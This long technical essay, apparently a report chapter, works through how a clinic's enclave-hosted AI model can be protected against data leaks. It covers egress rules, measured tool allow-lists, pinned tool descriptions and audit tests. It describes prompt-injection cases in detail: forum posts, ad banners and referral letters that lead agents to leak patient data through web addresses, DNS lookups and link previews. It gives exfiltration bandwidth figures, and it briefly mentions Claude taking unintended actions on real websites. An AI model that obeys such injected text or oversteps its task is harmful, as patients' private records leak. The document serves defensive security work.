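Tinfoil argues in its post that prompt injection is not a significant risk to its web search because Exa already returns reputable sources. Good ranking probably keeps out many pages that attackers set up, but a reputable site can still carry text from people it does not control.

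Kolluri and colleagues tested this situation with simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab, where attackers could write only forum posts or issue reports. Across four OpenAI models, hostile text diverted an ordinary agent in 36–61% of the Reddit trials and 15–29% of the GitLab trials. Li and colleagues put their attacks in advertising banners on web pages, because an honest site owner would not write an attack but might sell the ad space.

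Newer models resist hostile text far better. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's July 2026 models with the automated check on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given full access in its own programming agent, followed 19% of the same attacks. A service therefore cannot assume its model is resistant without testing it. In January, Tinfoil's query-writing model was gpt-oss-120b, which hostile text often misled in the tests by Bodea and colleagues.

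The damage a hostile page can do depends on which other tools the model has. If the model can only search, the page can make it put private details into its next query, but those details go to Exa, not to the page's author. If the model can also fetch pages, the details can reach the author in a web address, as in the referral-letter attack on the clinic. This works only if the fetching company requests the page live. The filter for personal data does not check these addresses.

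Tinfoil has since added an optional filter that removes results containing hostile instructions, but it warns in its November FAQ that the filter does not guarantee safe content. Because the clinic's assistant can also read patient records, the reputation of the search results does not justify leaving the filter off. The host should also let the model fetch only the exact addresses that a search returned, so that the model cannot add a patient's details to them.

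## Restricting where the service can send data

A hostile page may cause the clinic's model to write a patient's details into a web address, but those details still have to leave the enclave. An *egress rule* can stop them from leaving by limiting the network destinations that a service may send data to. Whether a remote user can rely on the rule depends first on where the rule runs.

### Where the rule runs

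| Where the rule runs | Who can change it unnoticed | Can a remote user verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measured code inside the enclave | Nobody, if the measurement also covers the list of destinations | Yes |
| An enclave type with no network of its own | Nobody can add a network, but the host's administrator decides where the one local connection leads | Only that the enclave has no network |
| A proxy or firewall on the host | Whoever administers the host or the cloud account | No |
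| A proxy in its own attested enclave | Nobody, if the measurement covers its rules | Yes, if the service sends all its traffic through a proxy that it has verified |

The route table in AEGIS is a rule in measured code. Evervault, a company that runs customers' software in enclaves, built a more general version. Neary's *How We Built Cages* describes a proxy inside the enclave that compares each destination with the customer's list of domains and blocks any that aren't on it. A customer who needs no outgoing connections can turn them off. The build then leaves out the networking code, which changes the measurement, so a user can tell which version is running.

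A reviewer still has to find out where the list of allowed destinations comes from. Evervault's proxy reads it from environment variables at startup. If the operator could set those variables at launch without changing the measurement, they could also add a destination.

A rule restricts where data can go only if the gateway is set to enforce it. AgenTrust's *cMCP* describes a gateway that includes its code, policy and configuration in the attestation report, and attests again whenever the policy changes. By default, the gateway blocks forbidden calls. In advisory mode it logs and forwards them, and in silent mode it forwards them without logging them. A relying party should therefore accept only measurements that correspond to the blocking mode.

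The rule also has to cover code that isn't written to follow it. Fabric's *Private networking and egress*, the documentation for a system that runs AI agents, warns that a tool or library can bypass a check in the agent's own process by opening a network connection directly. Evervault's *How we built Enclaves* (2024) describes a packet filter in the enclave's operating system that redirects all outgoing TCP traffic to the proxy. The published filter covers only TCP, which is enough in an enclave where the proxy is the only way out. In a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary network connection, the same filter would let UDP traffic, including most DNS queries, bypass the proxy.

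Evervault uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* describes them as virtual machines that can communicate only over a local socket with the *parent instance*, the ordinary virtual machine that created them. An enclave therefore needs a program on the parent to forward its internet traffic. In a walkthrough by AWS, that program reads its allow-list from a file on the parent. The enclave's measurement covers the whole enclave image but nothing on the parent, so the parent's administrator can edit the file or replace the program without changing the attestation report.

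Neary writes that a malicious library in an enclave without networking would have no way to steal data. This is true if the thief is an outsider, but the library could still send the data through the socket to the parent, where a dishonest operator could collect it. Removing the network therefore does little to protect a user who trusts neither the library nor the operator.

A rule on the host has the same weakness even when the data's owner writes it. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the enterprise that owns the data controls egress, but the platform operator provides the cluster and its networking, so the enterprise writes a rule for equipment that another company runs.

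Host rules are still useful because a hostile web page or compromised library usually doesn't control the host. Evervault enforces its list on both sides of the boundary, so traffic that bypasses the inner proxy is checked again outside.

Rules about the path or method of a request belong in measured code rather than in a host proxy. Microsoft's *Control egress*, which covers a sandbox service, requires full inspection of TLS traffic for such rules, because a proxy can apply them only if it can read the request. If the clinic's vendor put that proxy on an ordinary host, it would give up the protection that the enclave provides.

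### Controls on three cloud platforms

Nitro Enclaves, Google's Confidential Space and Azure's confidential containers all attest the software they start, but none has a documented attested setting that lists where that software may send data.

| | Nitro Enclaves | Confidential Space | Azure confidential containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | None, only a socket to the parent | Ordinary network, with inbound ports blocked by default | Ordinary network, which the design assumes the host may control |
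| Where an outgoing rule can sit outside the enclave | The proxy's file on the parent | Firewall or service perimeter in the cloud account | Firewall in the cloud account |
| Who can change that rule | The parent's administrator | The account's administrators | The account's administrators |
| What attestation covers | The whole enclave image | Boot software, kernel, container image and its configuration | The virtual machine's software and a policy on containers, commands, environment variables and storage |

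Confidential Space runs one container in a confidential virtual machine. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* assumes that the operator may be hostile and can change firewall rules and intercept connections. The software's author can restrict the operator with *launch policies*, which are labels on the container image. Google Cloud's *Create and customize workloads* lists eight launch policies, and none covers where the container can send data.

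The launch policies can nevertheless protect a filter that the vendor builds into the image. By default, the operator cannot replace the container's start-up command and can set only the environment variables that the image's author has named. The author should therefore not name the variable that holds the destination list. Another policy controls whether the program's printed output goes to the cloud's logging service. The default allows this only with a debug image, but if the author chooses "always", data can leave through the logs, which no network rule covers. Confidential Space starts only one container, so the filter and the tools have to share it.

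Azure can run several confidential containers in one confidential virtual machine. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) presents the design behind the version on Azure Container Instances. The design is meant to prevent an attack in which the host starts the right containers, waits until they pass attestation and receive secret data, and then adds a container with a security hole. The customer writes an execution policy, and the attestation report includes the policy's hash. Software inside the virtual machine checks every later request from the host against this policy.

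The policy covers 17 kinds of action, such as mounting a disk, creating a container and running a command, but it does not cover network destinations. The vendor can run its filter as one of the permitted containers and use the policy to fix the filter's image, command and environment variables, so that the host cannot restart the filter with a longer list of allowed destinations. In tests by Johnson and colleagues, enforcing a policy added less than 1% overhead on top of running in an enclave, so performance is not a reason to omit the policy.

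Microsoft also offers a product meant to stop data from leaving. *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms* describes it as a sandbox, built on the same containers, where several organisations can analyse shared data. The product was still in limited preview, and Microsoft tells customers not to process personal data in it, so the clinic cannot use it.

### How a rule identifies a destination

The simplest rule lists the IP addresses the service may contact. Large hosting companies put many customers behind one address, so a rule that permits the search company's address may also permit thousands of unrelated sites. Evervault rejected a design that relied only on addresses because, if a supplier changed its address, the enclave couldn't reach it until the enclave's owner redeployed the enclave. An IP rule also doesn't protect against the cloud operator, who can deliver the packets to any machine.

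A list of permitted domain names still works when addresses change, but the service needs DNS to turn each name into an address. Evervault's newer proxy looks up only names on the list and allows connections to the addresses in each DNS answer until that answer expires. An enclave without a network has to get these answers through its host. If the host replies with the address of its own machine, the proxy allows connections to that machine.

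TLS limits the damage because the impostor has no valid certificate for the domain name, so a client that checks certificates will refuse to connect. Evervault's first design required TLS for all outgoing traffic. The newer one also carries other protocols, which customers had asked for, so an application that sends unencrypted data must trust the host.

A proxy can instead read the server name that a TLS client sends in its opening message, as Evervault's first design did. But the client chooses that name, and TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate, so the proxy cannot confirm which server answered. On shared hosting, a malicious library could name a permitted site in the opening message and request another site once encryption starts, if the hosting company allows the mismatch. To prevent this, the measured host application can open the TLS connection, check the certificate and build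 the request itself, and give tools no direct access to the network.

A valid certificate can still belong to the wrong party, such as a previous owner of the domain or an attacker who briefly took over its DNS. The service can avoid this by using a *pinned key*, which means it accepts only one particular public key. But if the search company changes its key without warning, searches fail until the vendor releases an assistant with a new measurement. A pinned key also does not protect against a thief who has copied the private key.

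Redirects can defeat a rule that checks only the first address. A permitted site can send the client to another address, and much web software follows redirects automatically. Fabric's software applies its policy to the original address, the DNS answer and any redirect. In the clinic, the page fetcher should also treat each redirect as a new request.

### A proxy that forwards only to attested peers

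The strictest form of rule ignores names and addresses and asks what software is at the other end. COCOON, a network that runs AI workloads on Intel TDX machines and handles payments on the TON blockchain, includes a proxy of this kind. COCOON's *RA-TLS (Remote Attestation over TLS)* describes how it handles an outgoing connection:

1. The application sends its traffic to the proxy.
2. The proxy opens a TLS 1.3 connection to the destination, which presents a self-signed certificate with an attestation report inside.
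3. The proxy verifies the report and confirms that it contains a hash of the certificate's public key.
4. The proxy compares the measurements with its lists of permitted values, and checks that the evidence leads back to a known Intel root key.
5. If every check passes, the proxy forwards the traffic.

A host gains nothing here by supplying false DNS answers that direct traffic to its own machine, because that machine would fail the attestation check. The program that runs this check can also check incoming connections.

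The policy determines how strict the proxy is. COCOON's documentation warns that an empty list permits any value, so if the list of software images is empty, the proxy accepts any genuine TDX machine. An attacker could rent one and run a program that records everything it receives. Two other built-in policies, meant for development, accept fake reports or no report at all. The policy therefore has to be part of the measured configuration. The vendor also needs a filter that blocks direct connections, since an application could otherwise bypass the proxy.

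COCOON attests before the handshake and reuses each certificate for up to a day, which saves about 50 milliseconds per connection. Because the client supplies no nonce, someone who steals a certificate's private key can impersonate the destination until the certificate expires. COCOON accepts certificates of this age as fresh enough, but the clinic's riskier calls need a new attestation report each time.

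In the clinic, only the record store could pass such a proxy. The rule would block the web search and every ordinary web page, so the vendor would need a separate, weaker rule for those tools.

### How data leaves through a permitted destination

Many services accept data from any account, including an attacker's. In an example from Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning data exfiltration prevention*, a company permits Azure Storage because it keeps its own files there, and a malicious program can then upload those files to an attacker's account on the same service. Microsoft's remedy is a network policy that permits only particular storage accounts. For another shared service, Microsoft tells customers to replace a broad rule with two specific domain names.

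Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls* documentation has a similarly narrow rule for Confidential Space. The rule lets the service download certificates from storage, but only by reading objects in two projects. Both companies enforce these limits in the cloud network, where a remote user cannot verify them. The clinic's vendor can get much of the same effect in measured code if the host adds the credential for each service itself and removes any that the model or a tool supplied. Neither this nor a limit on destinations would have stopped postmark-mcp.

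A request can carry data even if the destination accepts no uploads, as in the referral-letter attack on the clinic. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the full addresses they receive. A DNS lookup can also leak data, because a query for a made-up name containing the data under an attacker's domain normally reaches the attacker's name server. A proxy that blocks the connection only after the lookup is too late to stop this. Evervault's check runs before the lookup and prevents the leak, but Microsoft's sandbox proxy leaves Azure DNS open even in its strictest inspection mode.

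Researchers have found leaks of this type in widely used products. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes a ChatGPT leak that needed no click and was reported to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft had the same problem in Bing Chat and restricted image loading in May 2023. The Record covered a later flaw, since fixed, in which a hostile email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send personal data to an outside website as part of a web address. The researchers said the leak left no network evidence for the business customer, presumably because the request came from OpenAI's servers.

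The request that leaks data can also come from the user's side. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram automatically fetch link previews, so a link in the model's answer can leak data before anyone clicks it. The enclave's egress rules don't apply to this request because the answer has already reached the user legitimately. The clinic's app should not load remote images or link previews, and a reviewer has to check the app as well as the assistant.

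OpenAI's Safe Url system checks the content of a request as well as its destination, and tries to detect when an address would pass information from the conversation to a third party. According to OpenAI, it then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. Labels on data could help the clinic's host make the same decision more reliably.

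Even services that handle no outside tools make outgoing connections. Tinfoil lists those of its router, which go to the company's control system, the model enclaves, and the public sources of releases and certificates that it needs to verify those enclaves. The control system receives token counts for billing. In Tinfoil's chat app, if an automated safeguard finds a violation, the enclave also sends out a flag with the conversation's identifier. A reviewer can compare such a short list with the source code, including the exact fields that each connection carries.

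### How much fits in a web address

The page fetcher can contact any site, so the vendor needs to know how much a hostile instruction could send through it. A web address can safely use at least 64 different characters, and each of these carries six bits. If the service permits addresses of up to 2,000 characters, one fetch carries:

2,000 × 6 / 8 = 1,500 bytes

At 1,500 bytes per fetch, sending out a 100 KB patient record takes about 67 fetches (100,000 / 1,500), ignoring the few characters taken up by the site's name. An attacker who can get the code interpreter to compress the text to a third of its size needs only about 23.

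A DNS name is much shorter, at most 253 characters, and is case-insensitive. At five bits per character, with some room for the attacker's domain, one lookup carries about 140 bytes, so the same record would take about 700 lookups.

The host can limit both the length of an address and the number of fetches. For a limit of n fetches per conversation and L characters per address, the most that can leave through the addresses is:

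bytes per conversation = n × L × 6 / 8

| Limit | Most that can leave per conversation | Needed for a 100 KB record |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 characters, any number of fetches | No limit | 67 fetches |
| 2,000 characters, 10 fetches | 15,000 bytes | 67 fetches in 7 conversations |
| 200 characters, 10 fetches | 1,500 bytes | 667 fetches in 67 conversations |
| A choice of 10 exact addresses, 10 fetches | About 4 bytes | About 241,000 fetches in 24,000 conversations |

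In the last row, the model can open only addresses that a search has returned. It can still send information through its choice of address, but choosing one of ten conveys only about 3.3 bits.

Limits on length and number protect whole records much better than they protect single facts. A name, a date of birth and a diagnosis fit in about 40 characters, so even the 200-character limit lets all three out in one fetch. The limits also have to apply across conversations. If a hostile letter stays in a patient's file and influences 20 conversations a day, the third row's limit delays the theft of the record only until the fourth day. The host therefore has to keep a running count for each patient and store it so that neither restarting the service nor restoring an old copy resets it.

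These limits can also block legitimate requests. Many legitimate addresses are longer than 200 characters, particularly file links that include a temporary access code. A limit of ten fetches could interrupt a doctor who is comparing several treatment guidelines. To choose the limits, the vendor can first measure address lengths and fetches per question in test conversations that contain no patient data. If the host prompts for approval when a request exceeds a limit, it should show the full address, because a shortened one could hide the part that carries the data.

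The broadest restriction is to cut off internet access entirely. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites.

The clinic can avoid going that far by letting the fetcher open only addresses exactly as they appear in search results. Doctors then can't open an address from a letter or follow a link within a page unless they paste the address in themselves. The host should accept a pasted address only from the doctor's own message and use it unchanged.

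## What a plugin allow-list in measured configuration proves

The clinic's vendor can put the list of permitted plugins into the assistant's measured configuration, next to the rules about destinations. A doctor's app can then verify from the attestation report that the host will offer the model only the tools on that list. How much the clinic can conclude about where patient data can go depends on which tools the list permits and what each entry contains.

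### What an entry can contain

| Entry | What it fixes | What can change while the assistant's attestation report stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin name | A label | The code, the operator, the address and the description |
| URL | The domain that the host contacts | The domain's owner, and the machine and code behind it |
| Server's public key | Whoever holds the private key | The server's code, tools and onward contacts |
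| Hash of the tool's description and parameters | The text the model reads and the form of the arguments | Everything the tool does with a call |
| Hash of plugin code run in the enclave | The plugin's code, and its libraries if the hash covers them | Files and settings that the plugin loads later, and any remote service it calls |
| Required measurement of a remote server | The code that handles the call at the other end | Anything outside that measurement, including later services that the code doesn't verify |

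The rows run roughly from weak to strong, but they detect different changes. If a server moves to a different host under the same name, as Kraishan found some had, a list of URLs blocks it but a list of names does not. The postmark-mcp backdoor would have changed a code hash, but it left the plugin's name unchanged, and probably its description too. A pinned public key does not protect against a poisoned description, because the genuine server sends the new text.

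The search company can start keeping queries without changing its URL, key or tool descriptions. Only a required measurement could expose that change, and the company can't provide one because it doesn't run an enclave.

A good entry therefore combines several rows. For the record store, it might look like this (the format is only an illustration):

```
server:       records.example
measurement:  9f2c...        # the one accepted version
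tools:
  read_record:  41d0...      # hash of the tool's definition
  add_note:     b87a...
```

The host refuses calls to any other tool on that server, as with the per-server lists in Attested Tool-Server Admission. If the records company later adds a `delete_record` tool, the model cannot call it.

### Pinning tool descriptions

To *pin* a tool description is to store a hash of it and refuse the tool if the hash changes:

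pin = H(canonical(name, description, parameters))

The canonical form puts the fields in a fixed order, so the hash doesn't change if a server merely reorders them. Each time the host fetches a server's tool list, it recomputes the hashes and drops any tool whose hash doesn't match before the model reads the description.

Pinning is meant to stop an attack in which a server changes a tool's description after the tool has been approved. DZone reports a June 2026 account of this attack from Microsoft's security team. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that inspects tool calls, uses such hashes as tool fingerprints. DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)* describes a lockfile that developers keep with their source code. The lockfile holds a hash of every tool, prompt and resource a server offers, so any change appears as a diff for someone to review.

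A lockfile on an ordinary disk protects the operator from the server, but the operator can edit it. To protect users from the operator too, an attested service has to include the pins in its measured configuration. Metere describes a monitor that instead records each definition when it first appears after the host admits a server. Nobody has to review the definitions in advance, but the monitor accepts whatever the server sends first, and a remote user cannot tell what that was.

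Each pin should apply to a specific tool on a specific server. Metere cites tests in which a hostile server registered the same name as a legitimate tool on another server and received the calls meant for that tool.

Exact pins also break when a server legitimately changes a description, and tools change often. The host could avoid some of these failures by giving the model the stored description instead of the server's, which would also keep poisoned changes to the description from reaching the model. But the server may have changed what a parameter means, as GitHub's did with the default privacy of a new repository, so the host should hold back consequential calls until someone has reviewed the change.

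Pins cover only the definition. A server whose description matches perfectly can put hostile instructions in its first result.

### Who could receive the data

Even an exact list of tools can leave the list of recipients open. Let P be the set of permitted tools. Let R(t) be everyone outside the verified enclaves who could receive readable data through tool t, either directly or from a service that t contacts. The possible recipients are the union over all permitted tools:

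R(P) = ⋃ R(t), for every t in P

For the clinic's four tools:

- R(code interpreter) = ∅, because it has no network access.
- R(record store) = {backup company} if the backups are readable, and ∅ if the record store encrypts them with a key that stays in its enclave.
- R(web search) = {search company, its index suppliers}.
- R(page fetcher) = W, where W is everyone who can run a website.

| Permitted tools | Possible recipients |
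|---|---|
| Interpreter, record store with encrypted backups, search | The search company and its index suppliers |
| Interpreter, record store with readable backups, search | The same, and the backup company |
| All four | Anyone who can run a website |

The union with W contains all of W, so no amount of work on the other three tools can shorten the last row.

A patient's record can reach the search company even though the record store never contacts that company, because the model may copy text from one tool's result into another tool's arguments. Without labels on the data, an auditor has to assume that anything the assistant can read could go to anyone in R(P).

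Some allow-list entries permit more than they appear to. A mail tool has one server address in the list, but it can send messages to anyone with an email address. A command shell is also a single entry, but it can start any program and open any connection that the sandbox permits. In Agentic AI Foundation's *From supervised shells to purpose-built MCP tools*, Pavan Madduri describes replacing a shell with a server that offers four named operations for reading GPU data. When a client requested the tool list, it received only those four. Madduri treats the tool list as one boundary among several, because the server process still has its own identity, device access and network connection.

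WhatsApp's AI features show how an entry called "web search" can leave unspecified who receives the data. According to the October 2026 revision of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a model in the enclave writes the query and sends it in plain text to Meta's ordinary infrastructure. Meta then directs it to "selected web search engine providers". R(web search) therefore contains Meta and whichever companies Meta selects. Meta doesn't link queries to the user's identity, shows the user each query, and allows at most five queries of 100 characters per prompt. Those 500 characters are still more than enough to disclose a patient's name and diagnosis.

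R(P) also doesn't measure how much each recipient could get, which depends on the limits on each request. The clinic needs both figures.

### What the list does prevent

Suppose the vendor wants to send every conversation to an analytics company. If the tool list is in an ordinary database, the vendor can add an analytics plugin with one edit, without users noticing. If the list is in the measured configuration, the same edit changes the measurement, and an app that accepts only the old reference value will not connect.

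This works only if each entry identifies its tool by more than a name. With a list of bare names, the vendor could leave "web search" on the list and attach that name to the analytics company's server. To prevent this, the entry for a local plugin needs a code hash, and the entry for a remote tool needs at least a URL or a key.

In some services, the client accepts any configuration that appears in a public log instead of one exact configuration, which makes updates easier. In Meta's system, Cloudflare keeps the log and signs a digest of each component, and WhatsApp's app checks those signatures before it sends any data. NCC Group (2025), which assessed the service for Meta, also says Cloudflare's logs cover enclave images and hashes of the model's prompts. A vendor could log its tool list the same way.

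Logging makes a change public but doesn't block it. The vendor could log a list with a new tool at 9:00, doctors' apps would accept it at 9:01, and an auditor might read it the next day. Auditors also need access to the content behind each log entry. Meta releases its binaries to eligible researchers but keeps models and system prompts private, so outsiders can tell when those change but not what changed. Tool descriptions are text for the model, much like a system prompt, and if a vendor kept them private, auditors would have only a hash.

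Meta describes its log as a simple list, without the tree of hashes that other transparency logs use to expose altered entries, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep the record intact. Meta publishes a revocation list of withdrawn components every three hours, and each signature on it is valid for 24 hours. An operator who kept presenting an older list could in principle continue using a withdrawn component for up to a day.

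### When each side is right

The sceptics are right about any list of bare names. They are also right about the clinic's list as long as it includes an unrestricted page fetcher, because the report then cannot rule out any recipient. And they are right that even a precise entry does not show the clinic what the search company does with a query.

The defenders are right that a measured list is worth having even then. With it, an auditor can examine four tools instead of considering every tool the vendor might have connected, and can see that only the fetcher has open-ended recipients. The clinic can then focus on restricting or removing the fetcher. If a measured egress rule limits it to 20 publishers of medical guidelines, R(page fetcher) shrinks from W to those publishers, their hosting companies and anyone they pass data to.

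Both arguments assume that the host uses only the measured list. Ordinary features of a deployed service can make that assumption false even if nobody attacks the enclave.

### How a service can bypass its own list

If the host downloads its tool list from the vendor after launch, the list can change while the code stays the same. zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack, Phala's open-source system for running containers in Intel TDX virtual machines, describes two files that could hold such a list. Dstack adds the hash of the first, the main configuration file, to a measurement register before it requests the application's keys. The second is an optional file for the application's own settings, which comes from the same shared folder on the host. None of the five events that dstack records before requesting the keys covers this file, so if an assistant read its tool list from there, the list could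 change without changing the recorded values.

The application can close this gap by recording an event of its own:

new register value = H(old register value ‖ H(tool list))

The register accepts additions but no deletions, so the operator cannot erase an earlier list. The client still has to compare the recorded hash with the one it expects.

**Environment variables** are named settings that a program receives when it starts. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta's system loaded them from files after the chip had taken the measurement. A malicious insider could have set `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes a program load extra code, and used that code to copy every message to a secret server. The attestation report would still have been valid. Meta now rejects dangerous variables and restricts values to letters, digits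 and a few symbols such as dots and dashes.

That fix deals with the code-loading attack, but a vendor should not copy it to protect a tool server's address. A domain name contains only characters that the filter permits, so `collector.example` would pass. Under Trail of Bits' stricter rule, an enclave must either measure each piece of data it loads or treat it as hostile.

Dstack's measured file lists the names of permitted variables, but their values arrive separately, encrypted. Phala's documentation shows a configuration with the placeholder `${DATABASE_URL}` where the address would go. If the clinic's vendor wrote `${SEARCH_URL}` in the same way, the measured file would fix the placeholder but not the destination. The encryption hides the value from the cloud operator, but the vendor still chooses it, and the list is supposed to constrain the vendor. Passwords and API keys can arrive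 this way, but the measured file should contain the actual addresses.

Many chat applications let users connect their own tool servers, which a measured list cannot include in advance. A doctor who adds a personal calendar has chosen that recipient, so the addition is not a breach. But if the vendor keeps each doctor's connected tools in an ordinary database, the vendor can add one in the doctor's name. To prevent this, the doctor's app can sign the list and send it over the attested connection, and measured code in the host can check the signature. The clinic may also want to forbid user-added tools in any conversation where a patient's record has been opened.

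If an allow-list entry names only a server, a host that fetches the tool list again during a conversation will offer the model any tools the server has added. A closed list of tools with pinned definitions stops this, as long as the host applies it to every fetch.

### cMCP as a worked case

AgenTrust's cMCP, launched as a developer preview in June 2026, puts a measured policy between an agent and its tools. The agent sends each tool call to the cMCP gateway, which can run in an enclave. According to AgenTrust, it works as follows:

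1. Before it accepts any calls, the gateway hashes its installed code, its policy files and its configuration. On AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, it puts the resulting digest in the free field of the attestation report.
2. For each call, a policy engine in the enclave decides whether to allow the call, refuse it or remove part of its content. The rules are in Cedar, an existing policy language.
3. The gateway adds the call and the decision to a log in which hashes link the entries.
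4. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record with a key that stays in the enclave.

The operator also supplies a catalogue of approved tools in a separate file that the configuration points to. AgenTrust's verification program has separate options for checking the policy hash and the catalogue hash, and an auditor should use both.

The chip signs whatever the software puts in the free field, so a different program in a genuine enclave could write the digest of the approved policy there and then ignore the policy. The relying party therefore also has to compare the launch measurement with a reference value for an image that contains the real gateway. The setting for an expected measurement is optional in cMCP's configuration.

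An operator should name the hardware explicitly, because automatic selection can choose a type with lower assurance. Except on Azure confidential virtual machines, the October version looks for a TPM before SEV-SNP or TDX, so the gateway would choose the TPM on a machine that also has one of the others. A TPM is a security chip that records which software started but doesn't encrypt the program's memory. AgenTrust rates it as medium assurance and the other two as high. According to Siddique, the project had tested its SEV-SNP and TDX verification on genuine hardware evidence by July, but not yet its TPM verification.

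AgenTrust's *TRACE* defines the format of the signed records. Each record contains the hardware platform and measurement, the hash of the policy files, the enforcement mode, the number of tool calls and a hash of the transcript. Anyone with the transcript can use its hash to check that nobody has altered it. In the October version of cMCP, the records also list each call's tool, the class of data involved and the decision. Without special hardware, cMCP still signs its records, but the signature then proves only that someone with the key produced them.

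Suppose a doctor's session reads one patient file and runs two searches. cMCP's record of the session can show that the clinic's approved policy permitted all three calls, but not what the search company did with the queries, because the upstream tool server is outside the enclave, according to cMCP's documentation. Siddique also points out that attestation does not prove that the policy is the right one. If the clinic approves a policy that allows free-text searches, cMCP will record a search that sends out a patient's name as a permitted call.

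AgenTrust now describes its guarantee more carefully. In June, it wrote that only the signed record left the enclave, which cannot be literally true of a gateway that sends calls to outside tools. By October, it acknowledged that what the host and the network provider can read also depends on the egress policy. The project also lists risks it has not closed, including settings injected at run time, packages with lookalike names, and performance-monitoring software that captures the contents of calls.

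A gateway must also interpret each call exactly as the tool server will. Guan (2026) examined agentgateway, a different open-source gateway, and found that the two interpretations can differ when the gateway translates between protocols, inspects a request body, or reuses a session. If the gateway reads one patient's identifier in a request and the server acts on another, the gateway's record will be genuine but will name the wrong patient. No gateway can check calls that go around it, so the agent must have no other route to the network.

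### The clinic's list

| Tool | Entry in the measured configuration | Possible recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | Hash of its code and libraries, with no network access | None |
| Record store | Domain, one required measurement, and pinned definitions for reading records and adding notes | None, if it encrypts its backups |
| Web search | Domain written out in full, a pinned definition, and fixed-format queries | The search company and its index suppliers |
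| Page fetcher | Hash of its code, and a rule that accepts only exact addresses from search results or the doctor | Any site in the search index, and any site whose address the doctor pastes in |

The fetcher is still the problem, but the vendor could solve it by getting page text from the search company's stored copies instead of contacting each site. The search company would learn which results the model opened, but it is already a recipient, and the sites themselves would receive nothing. Every row would then have a short list of recipients. But doctors would sometimes read an outdated copy of a page, and they could no longer open pages that the search company hadn't stored.

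## Auditing the finished service

The clinic now has a measured list of tools and the possible recipients for each. An auditor still has to check whether the running service keeps to that list, and it helps to start with one specific claim. For example, the clinic might claim that with the page fetcher switched off, only the clinic, the search company and the search company's index suppliers can read anything that leaves the verified enclaves.

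| Test | What a pass shows | What it misses | How failure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the measurement | The published source and configuration produce the running program | Flaws in that source, and anything the enclave loads unmeasured | The hashes differ |
| List outgoing connections | Every destination in the code has a known purpose and known fields | Connections that an attacker creates through a bug | A destination or field that the claim leaves out |
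| Compare with test traffic | The tested tasks contacted only listed destinations | Connections with a rare trigger | An unlisted address, or more data than the listed fields need |
| Swap a tool server's code | The assistant refuses software it has not approved | Approved software with a flaw | The changed server receives a token or an argument |
| Plant marked data | The tested prompts sent no markers to the wrong tool | Reworded data, and prompts that nobody tried | A marker in a tool's arguments |
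| Disable each tool | The tool is really off, and which claims depend on it | Leaks that need several tools together | Traffic continues, or the measurement stays the same |

Any of the six tests can disprove the claim, but passing all six does not prove it. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about audits of mathematical privacy guarantees, where one successful attack refutes a guarantee but a failed attack does not rule out a stronger attack.

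Auditing a finished service takes weeks. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists twelve weeks of effort and 28 findings, eight of them high severity.

### Rebuild the measurement

The auditor needs the source code, the configuration file, the build instructions and the reference value. They build the image, compute its measurement, and compare the result with the reference value and with a new attestation report from the live service. For a service like Tinfoil's, this includes checking the hash of the configuration file.

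An auditor needs to do more than look up the release in a public log. Tinfoil explains that its log proves which binary GitHub built, but that an auditor has to rebuild the binary to confirm that it matches the source.

Small differences between build machines can change the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty. AWS recommends using an identical build environment everywhere and fixing the base image by its hash. But until someone explains the mismatch, the source code is poor evidence about the running service.

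Even a perfect match does not cover unmeasured data that the enclave reads. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's enclaves accepted unmeasured ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have used them to describe a fake device with access to the enclave's memory, without invalidating the attestation report. Meta has since fixed this. An auditor should list every file, variable and table that the enclave reads at start-up, and find the code that checks each one.

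Tinfoil's *confidential-websearch* (2026), the documentation for its search server's code, shows why settings belong on that list. In the June version, the server reads its filter settings from environment variables. Another variable turns on a test mode, which adds a web address that returns the arguments of the most recent tool call. Users would probably notice this mode because the server gives canned search results, but the auditor should still confirm that the measured configuration fixes all these variables.

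A match today also doesn't show that the service matched last month. Tinfoil puts a hash of each enclave's attestation report in its TLS certificate, so public certificate logs contain a trace of every enclave start. Tinfoil offers no supported tool for checking that trace afterwards, so the clinic should save the reports its apps receive.

### List every outgoing connection

The auditor searches the source code and its libraries for anything that can send data, including network calls, DNS lookups, child programs, logs and crash reports. For each connection, the auditor records the destination, who can change that destination, and the exact fields the connection carries.

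According to Tinfoil's documentation, its search server contacts Exa, sends usage reports to Tinfoil's control system, calls a model that runs the filters in an enclave, and requests a list of popular domains from Cloudflare. A short description of the server might mention only Exa. The Cloudflare request affects security even if it carries no user data, because pages from roughly the 500,000 most visited domains skip the filter for hostile instructions by default. A hostile forum post on a popular site would therefore get through.

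Tinfoil says its router's usage reports contain token counts, the model, the time, the API key and various identifiers, and it links to the code that builds these records. An auditor can read that code to check that no field can hold text from a prompt.

The vendor's own code may be a small part of what needs checking. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) present CORDE, an attested agent service that logs every disclosure, in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. They wrote a program to check that the code handling user data cannot write it anywhere unapproved. The relevant blocks of the agent came to 184 lines, but the program had to examine 41,622 low-level operations, most of them in libraries. It finished in under eight minutes, but it does not check the model server or the code that makes network connections, so people still have to read those.

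### Compare the list with real traffic

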